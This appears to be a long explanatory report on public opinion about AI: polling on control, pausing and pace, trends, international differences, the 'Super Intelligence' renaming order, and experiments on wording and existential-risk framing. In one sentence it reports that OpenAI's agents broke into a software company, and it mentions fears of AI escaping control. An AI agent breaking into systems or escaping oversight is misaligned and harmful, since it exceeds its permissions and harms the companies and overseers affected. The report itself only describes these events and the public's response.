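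Statements about control get the highest agreement of all. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. Of those voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Another statement, which 84% agreed with, combined two claims: that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. A voter who accepted the first claim but distrusted Congress had no good way to answer.

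It is also hard to see why anyone would oppose an off switch with no drawbacks. The survey didn't specify who would hold the switch, how it would work or what people would have to give up for it. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important. People can want all of these at once when they don't have to choose between them.

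Some pollsters did mention a drawback, and support mostly remained high. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. Easy questions are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the high support for control, although support for an off switch would probably fall below 86% if the question mentioned a drawback.

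### Pause, slow down or ban

Questions about the pace of AI are more directly political, because a senator can quote the answer in support of a bill. Like the September polls, the AP-NORC poll asked about pace in the autumn of 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) reports an earlier poll, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes another, by Axios and Harris.

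| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, Sept 2026 | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks; or continue, for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, Sept 2026 | Slowing down would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University, Sept 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
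| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | Development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Fox News, Dec 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks; or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower; or move fast and risk mistakes | 77% slower, 23% fast |

Support for halting AI is 48% in Politico's poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. The most likely reason is that Politico didn't offer slowing down as an answer. People who wanted AI companies to slow down had to choose between pausing and carrying on, and many presumably chose to pause. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, and it was the most popular one. CBS, like Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

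Politico also gave a reason for each side. "Good enough" appeals to people who like the AI they have and see no need for more, and who may not be worried at all. "Significant benefits" probably increased support for continuing, which reached 31%. Reuters and Ipsos gave no reason to oppose a slowdown, and only 13% of respondents called it a bad thing. Nearly a third gave no clear answer.

The two largest majorities come from the two oldest polls, in which everyone took a side. The Axios Harris wording strongly favored one answer, because one option had companies getting AI right and the other had them making mistakes. Surprisingly, 23% still chose the second option. Fox gave a better argument for moving fast, competition with China, but only about 20% chose that option.

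In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended largely on the alternative offered. The ban would have stopped companies building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Similarly, 57% supported a local ban on data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% did when it was data centres with guardrails.

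These voters weren't necessarily confused. A person who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban in one pairing and reject it in the other, just as someone may prefer soup to going hungry and steak to soup. Since 63% chose the ban over no regulation and 66% chose standards over the ban, at least

63 + 66 − 100 = 29%

must have done exactly that. A campaign for a ban could quote the 63% and a company opposed to one could quote the 21%, and each would be using honest numbers from the same voters. The more useful finding is the ranking, which neither number gives alone.

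Despite this variety, going at full speed loses in every poll that offers it, with between 13% and 31% support, depending on how one reads the Reuters answers. It is therefore safe to say that Americans want AI companies to be more careful, but not that they want a pause.

### Whether opinion has changed

Because wording matters so much, people who want to show a change in opinion have to compare answers to the same question. Fox found 80% support for careful development in December 2025, and Politico found 48% support for a pause in September 2026. As far as anyone can tell, support for caution did not collapse in those nine months, and the two figures can't show that it did because the questions were different.

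The longest of these series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
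| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern has risen by 15 points, but nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. Concern has barely changed since. This pattern fits poorly with the claim that AI's growing abilities have steadily turned the public against it, and with the claim that people relax as they get used to it.

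Overall concern stayed flat, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Rutgers researchers found a similar split by political party. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Americans confident in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

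In Quinnipiac's shorter series on harm and good in daily life, 44% expected more harm than good in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. The 11-point rise between April and March seems to have come mostly from people who had been undecided. The share with no opinion fell seven points, from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell four, from 38% to 34%.

Polls of different people vary by chance, so small changes mean little. If two polls have margins of error of *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin for the difference between them is

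√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the margin for a change between two polls like it is about 4.7 points. The 11-point rise is well outside that, and the two-point fall between March and September is well inside it. The summer's incident with OpenAI's agents and the September warnings therefore made no visible difference to the answers, perhaps because the question is about daily life, and an agent breaking into a software company doesn't affect most people's. Reuters and Ipsos reported that 39% saw a negative impact on society, the highest share since they began asking in March. That was three points higher than in August, but each poll had a margin of about three points, so the rise could easily be chance.

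Annenberg avoided part of this problem by interviewing the same 1,241 adults twice, in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share expecting a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which was not a statistically significant change, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose significantly, from 49% to 61%. People had evidently become more hostile to data centres without becoming gloomier about the technology in general. Individual answers were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, so a fair number of people changed their answers in ways that cancelled out.

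Polls that repeat the same question over time can still show different trends. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, while Pew's measure of concern hardly changed. Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects and Pew asks how they feel about it, so people could have begun to notice AI's benefits without worrying any less. Repeating a question rules out wording as the cause of a change in the answers, but it only tracks opinion on what that question asks.

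Polls also differ in whom they survey. The AI Policy Institute and Pew asked very similar questions in June 2026 and found overall concern at 56% and 52%. But the institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those over 64, while Pew's youngest and oldest groups were four points apart. The institute polled likely voters from online panels that people volunteer to join, and Pew polled all adults from its own standing panel. These sampling differences seem to partly explain why the age patterns differ.

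### In people's own words

Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but someone then has to sort the responses. In the spring of 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults speak their views into a microphone. Its report, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), classes the largest group, 33%, as "concerned but mixed". A man from Ohio called AI "scary and intriguing at the same time" and said he was enjoying it for now. He might have chosen "equally both" in Pew's question, but the ABC poll would have required him to call AI good or bad.

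The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the spread of misinformation and fakes. Human extinction wasn't among them, though many people called it a risk when pollsters raised it. People who tick "significant risk" may be sincere and yet never have thought about extinction until somebody asked, or they may find their jobs more pressing. The respondents also answered months before the September warnings. In the autumn, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC poll still put job losses first, including his own, before he brought up *The Terminator*.

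The Slingshot interviews also showed that people judge a concrete case differently from a general one. Respondents leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it in general, but when interviewers described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported that use than opposed it. Many of them distinguished AI that analyses information from AI that makes the decision, which the general question had not prompted them to do.

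Metaphors are another way to find out what people have in mind. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for a metaphor for AI, and collected more than 12,000 answers over 12 months. They identified 20 dominant metaphors and used language models to score how human, warm and competent each answer made AI seem. On average, Americans described AI as warm and competent. Over the year, scores for human-likeness rose by 34% and for warmth by 41%. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI in human terms.

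These results are much more favorable to AI than Pew's, although half of Americans were already more concerned than excited by 2023. Someone can compare AI to a helpful assistant and still worry about how it will change the office. The metaphors mostly describe what people think AI is like to deal with, while Pew asks about its growing place in everyone's life. Language models also scored the metaphors, and they may have rated sarcastic ones as warm. Still, the metaphors helped predict who trusted AI and was willing to use it, so they seem to reflect real attitudes.

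### Differences between countries

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries on the same dates. Americans differed mainly in how many chose the highest level of risk. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, from the news site Irtafax, reports that an average of 12% across the countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% in the United States. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk. Loupia (2026) gives the French figure as 62.3% in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, while Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

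Those last figures also appear in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, whose title means that panic about AI is spreading around the world. A single poll can't show a trend, and this one covered only six rich Western countries. Public First also had to translate "moderate" and "significant" for France, Germany and Spain, and words for degrees of risk rarely match exactly between languages. A difference of a few points between Germany and Britain may be partly due to the words used in each language.

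*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a wider gap on present harm in a nine-country survey. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But when asked about AI's merits, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so the lower figure doesn't mean that continental Europeans approve of AI. In all nine countries, men were more positive than women.

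Attitudes toward AI look much more positive worldwide. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Politico's poll came out the same month, and both results can be correct even for the same country, because people may feel good about a technology they use every day and still see a moderate risk that it will end in disaster.

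China is usually among the countries most favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey published in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Respondents had to agree or disagree, and the tendency to agree with any statement varies between countries. But even if a fifth of the Chinese respondents would have agreed with anything, 79% of the rest must have meant it. The sample is a bigger problem. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole, so the figure may be a poor guide to opinion in rural China. The question also concerns products and services, and a person can like a translation app without having any view on whether humans will stay in charge.

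## Whether the name and description of AI change opinion

President Trump thinks AI has the wrong name. In late 2025 he suggested "supreme intelligence" but said the choice belonged to the industry's leaders, according to Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”*. On 19 September 2026, in the same week as the Politico and CBS polls, he called the existing name "inaccurate, and very ineloquent" and asked his followers on Truth Social and X to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Almost 30,000 people voted within about an hour, according to NDTV Profit's *'Very Ineloquent’: Trump Calls For Public Vote To Rename Artificial Intelligence*.

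The next day Trump took "Supreme" off the list. Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?* reports that he said the name was losing badly because people associated it with the Supreme Court. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) says he removed it because it had angered some of his religious followers, and both explanations may be true.

A few days later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the new name would be "super intelligence", which had not been an option in the first vote, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*. He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and in the same speech he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. "Super" then beat "superior" in a second online vote, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to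 call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The voters were people who follow the president online, and he had already told them which answer he preferred.

### The order of 29 September

Trump signed the executive order on 29 September, the day technology companies signed their voluntary accord. Hindustan Times prints the order in full. Executive agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants, and the order doesn't bind companies or the public.

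The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field, and that they do more than imitate human intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, the order also has a less formal aim of improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that people have set. Software that suggests films therefore counts as Super Intelligence. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, but until somebody adopts one, "AI" and "SI" refer to the same things. Under the current definition, choosing between the two terms is equivalence framing, like choosing between "saved" and "die" in the disease experiment.

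The case against the old name is reasonable. "Artificial" can mean made by people, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers, and Trump is right that the second meaning is unflattering. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) describes it as a deliberately abstract label that could cover mathematicians, psychologists and engineers. Scientists were never all happy with it either, though the economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1969 that it might be easier "to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

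### A name already in use

The most practical objection to the new name, "superintelligence", is that researchers were already using it for AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. When Alexandr Wang warned in November that people might not keep control of superintelligence, he meant a system far beyond today's. Someone who knew the term only from federal websites could think he meant the chatbot on their phone.

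The confusion could affect legislation. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence. As the executive branch uses the word, such a ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will reserve the term for systems that meet or come close to the researchers' standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

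Other critics say the name exaggerates. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks developers have a strong incentive to use such a name and calls it "just marketing". This objection gets weaker as the best systems improve, but the order applies the same word to those systems and the film recommender.

The name could also frighten people. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told AFP in a report published by eNCA that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" seems far more worrisome. In a September CNN/SSRS poll cited in The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, 88% of Americans were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. Few people who fear AI seem worried that it is fake. Even Trump said on 4 December that AI "might be too super" at times and that people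 had to be a little careful.

NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, criticized the administration for responding with a new name when the companies themselves had warned that AI might be advancing faster than its safeguards.

### Who says "SI"

On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) reported that the White House was still using the old term that day.

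The Navy responded to the order by telling all its personnel to switch to the new name and giving commanders 30 days to check their public material, according to Simkins (2026) in *A ‘super’ rebrand*. On 13 November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address but the same programmes. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* adds that, under Marine Corps guidance, the rules on security, privacy and responsible use don't change with the name.

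Civilian departments were less consistent. By early November, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was asking companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres, while recent press releases from the health department did not use the new term, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). In December, Giella found that the State Department introduced one programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times further down the page.

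Outside the executive branch, few people have switched from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* reports a Washington Post finding that about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term, although nearly all of the same politicians had adopted "Gulf of America". In all 50 states, people searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more often than for "super intelligence". Elon Musk agreed to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and Meta has used the new term. A lobbyist told AFP that companies would probably use it when talking to the administration.

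Trump then said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. Lawyers doubt that it can, because an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency could not force companies to use particular wording, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a summary of an article in The Atlantic. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, in *We're Going to Need to Start Moving On*, objected to naming people as enemies for their choice of words and compared "Super Intelligence" to progressive coinages such as "Latinx". Both terms now signal something about the speaker's politics, which may be one reason that people outside politics avoid them.

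### Has anyone tested the new name?

No published poll seems to have tested whether calling AI "Super Intelligence" changes how people feel about it. A pollster could easily test this by asking half the sample, chosen at random, how they feel about "artificial intelligence" and the other half how they feel about "Super Intelligence". Any difference larger than chance would be due to the name.

Tests of wording have found effects on other subjects. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz tested the two names on Americans. Among Republicans, 44% thought the phenomenon was real when the question used "global warming", compared with 60% when it used "climate change". Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% with either name. A new name for AI might also change opinion in only one party.

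The nearest thing to evidence on "Super Intelligence" comes from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses, which now asks about Super Intelligence and notes that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the share of firms choosing each answer when asked whether they use it:

| | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November | Change |
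|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% | −0.4 |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% | −3.9 |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% | +4.3 |

The rise in uncertain answers seems to be matched almost entirely by a fall in "no" answers. This would make sense if the name had confused firms, because a firm that uses a chatbot every day knows it does, while a firm that doesn't might wonder whether it already has Super Intelligence. But the bureau's files don't show when the new wording began, and nobody divided the firms at random, so something else may have caused the change. Either way, the survey measures whether firms understand the question, not whether they like AI.

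Questions about superintelligence in the research sense give a rough idea of the name's associations. In another survey by Public First, the firm behind Politico's poll, just 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. They were judging a future technology, so the result doesn't show how people would react to the word as a new name for existing AI. But it suggests that the name is an odd choice for a product meant to be liked.

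### Two institutes drop "safety"

Two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

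These names frame the problem differently. "Security" brings to mind an enemy, and so suggests misuse, while "safety" also covers accidents and misaligned systems. "Standards and innovation" doesn't mention a danger. But the names are only a rough guide to what the institutes do. The British institute kept working on loss of control under its new name, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, the effort to prevent misalignment. The American centre still tests AI systems for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

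Ministers were mainly telling companies and other governments what to expect, and they changed the institutes' priorities along with their names. If opinion of the institutes had changed afterwards, nobody could have said whether the name or the new priorities had caused it. The effect of the name "Super Intelligence" would be easier to isolate, because the technology didn't change with it. This renaming is also much more ambitious, because Trump wants the whole public to use the new name.

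### The case against human-like language

Critics also object to anthropomorphic language, which ascribes human abilities or traits, such as thinking or wanting, to a machine. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects their objections. The linguist Emily Bender has criticised calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the system perceives things. Others think such language leads people to overestimate what AI can do, which could make them fear for their jobs or persuade a police force to rely on facial recognition. Some worry that children, old people and the sick will trust machines too much.

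The description may also affect whom readers blame. If a newspaper reports that an AI system "decided" to reject a tenant, readers may overlook the landlord's responsibility.

Most of these arguments assume that the words change what readers think, but until recently few researchers had tested this. An early test was *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* by Markus Langer, Tim Hunsicker and colleagues (2022). In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they used different terms, such as those in the title, for systems that make or support decisions. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

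Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga and colleagues (2024) got a different result for longer descriptions in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written either with or without human-like terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products that sounded human. Trust seemed to depend more on the kind of product in combination with the kind of human-like wording. Bender was one of the researchers, so a preference for describing machines as people is unlikely to explain the result.

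A name may affect opinion more when people know little else about a system. Someone told only that "an algorithm" or "an AI" will assess them has to guess the rest from the word, whereas someone told what the product does has less to guess.

### An experiment with 815 readers

Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of opinions, including fear of losing control. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept the 815 responses from people who got at least seven of nine reading-comprehension questions right.

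Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages taken from published articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which choose what a shop or video service shows its customers. Each set of pages had two versions, with the same content worded differently. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

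Hou and colleagues compared how far opinions moved in each group:

effect of the wording = change after the human-like text − change after the plain text

Suppose agreement that humans may lose control rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale after the human-like text and by 0.2 after the plain one. The effect of the wording would be the difference, 0.1 points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything the two groups had in common, such as spending half an hour thinking about AI.

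The results are reported as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, here that there is an effect and that there is none. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. If the data favor neither hypothesis by a factor of at least 3, the result is inconclusive. A Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, while a nonsignificant result in an ordinary significance test means only that the test didn't find one.

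With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, the effectiveness of safety testing and AI's impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

The results for each technology alone were less clear. For shopping recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on ten outcomes, including loss of control. For language models, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes, gave weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, and was inconclusive on the other five, including loss of control. The combined result is therefore better evidence about recommendation systems than about language models, though people who argue about losing control of AI are rarely thinking of recommendation systems.

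More surprisingly, the evidence for both technologies favoured no effect on how much responsibility readers gave to developers. Yet the human-like text about recommendation systems described the systems as influencing what people buy, while the plain text described companies as using them to do it. This changes the culprit, much as "Companies are selling AI systems that they cannot reliably control" does. The questions may partly explain the lack of effect, because each described a particular incident, minor or more serious, and readers could work out for themselves who was at fault. In one minor incident, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours.

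### The alarming text

Hou and colleagues also tested whether a single reading could change anyone's opinion of AI at all. They gave 97 of the 815 participants excerpts from articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's growing capabilities to the power of nuclear weapons.

These readers came away with a worse view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of 36.87). A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change is, so a modest shift shared by nearly everyone could produce even the larger figure.

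The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is odd for a text about catastrophe. One likely reason is the small sample of 97 people. Another is that participants rated different statements about control before and after reading. This did not bias the comparison in the main experiment, because both groups got the same statements and any difference between the statements cancelled out. But the people who read the catastrophe text had no comparison group, so a change in their answers could come from the text or from the new statements. The questions on safety testing also changed between rounds, so that result is less reliable than its Bayes factor suggests. The question about society does not have this problem, though some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

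The evidence suggested that the alarming text didn't change how much participants blamed users or developers for harm, or their overall view of whether AI would replace human work. Afterwards, though, they described a chatbot in somewhat more human terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.671, and elsewhere they call a slightly higher one weak.

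Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If so, the choice of facts would deserve more attention from campaigners and press officers than the choice of verbs. But critics of human-like language mostly worry about years of exposure, and this experiment lasted 38 minutes on average. By 2026, American adults had long been reading about machines that "think" and "hallucinate", and a few pages without those words could hardly undo that. The metaphors that Myra Cheng and colleagues collected became more human-like within a year, which would fit a slow effect of language but would fit equally well with chatbots having become better conversation partners.

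If such wording changed the mind of one American adult in a hundred, that would be more than two million people, but an experiment of this size would probably miss it. Prolific's participants are not typical of the country in age or education, and the main texts were neutral explainers, so advertisements and sermons might have different effects. No one in the experiment talked to a chatbot that calls itself "I", which is how many people now encounter human-like language about AI.

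## What reading about AI risk does to people's views

Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for their alarming text, but other researchers have given different groups different facts about AI and compared their opinions afterwards. Some wanted to know which warnings work. Others tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction make people neglect the harm AI is already doing.

### The distraction hypothesis

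Critics complain that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, fraud and faked images. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, became prominent in 2023, when AI researchers argued publicly about which dangers deserved priority. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial as saying that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought that focusing on existential threats drew attention away from more important things. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports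 that Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in steps. Talk of extinction makes AI sound immensely powerful, which attracts investment. It also gives technology executives a leading part in policy debates, where they can argue for regulating themselves. Companies then steer the conversation towards the future, and legislators write bills about systems that don't exist yet. Meanwhile, tenants rejected by biased programs get no help. The argument depends on attention being limited, so that time a committee spends on superintelligence is taken away from issues like facial recognition.

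It could also work the other way. Someone who learns about one danger of AI may become more suspicious of AI in general.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments on 10,800 different people. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

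One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms.

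The effects of those headlines were:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
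| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Without the adjustment, at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of those (69 × 0.05 = 3.45) would have appeared to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

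The catastrophe headlines strengthened readers' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a step. They did not consistently lower any rating of present harms. The best evidence for distraction is the −0.42 effect in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold. But the effect was slightly positive when Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in the larger third experiment.

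They could still have missed a small effect. The figures for that last question imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the headlines could have lowered the perceived impact of present harms by up to 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, which would be a slight distraction at most. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

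Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the catastrophes included human extinction and the present harms included biased software. One likely reason is that the scale stopped at ten, so someone who had given job losses a nine could rate extinction only slightly higher.

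As with other questions about importance, participants could rate every danger highly, even though nobody can give every danger their full attention. The ratings also can't test one version of the complaint. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people may come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of preventing an apocalypse, and a person could do that while still rating those harms as highly as before.

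### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

Many critics worried more about institutions than about newspaper readers. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of existential risk distracted politicians. He writes that when policymakers spoke of AI risks a few years earlier, they meant proven ones such as discrimination. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But this sequence is weak evidence that one led to the other, and ordinary lobbying alone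 could explain her push to weaken the Act.

Swoboda and colleagues offer examples on the other side. (One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.) In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These cases show that politicians can address present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more they would otherwise have done. The researchers concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do little against a system that escapes control.

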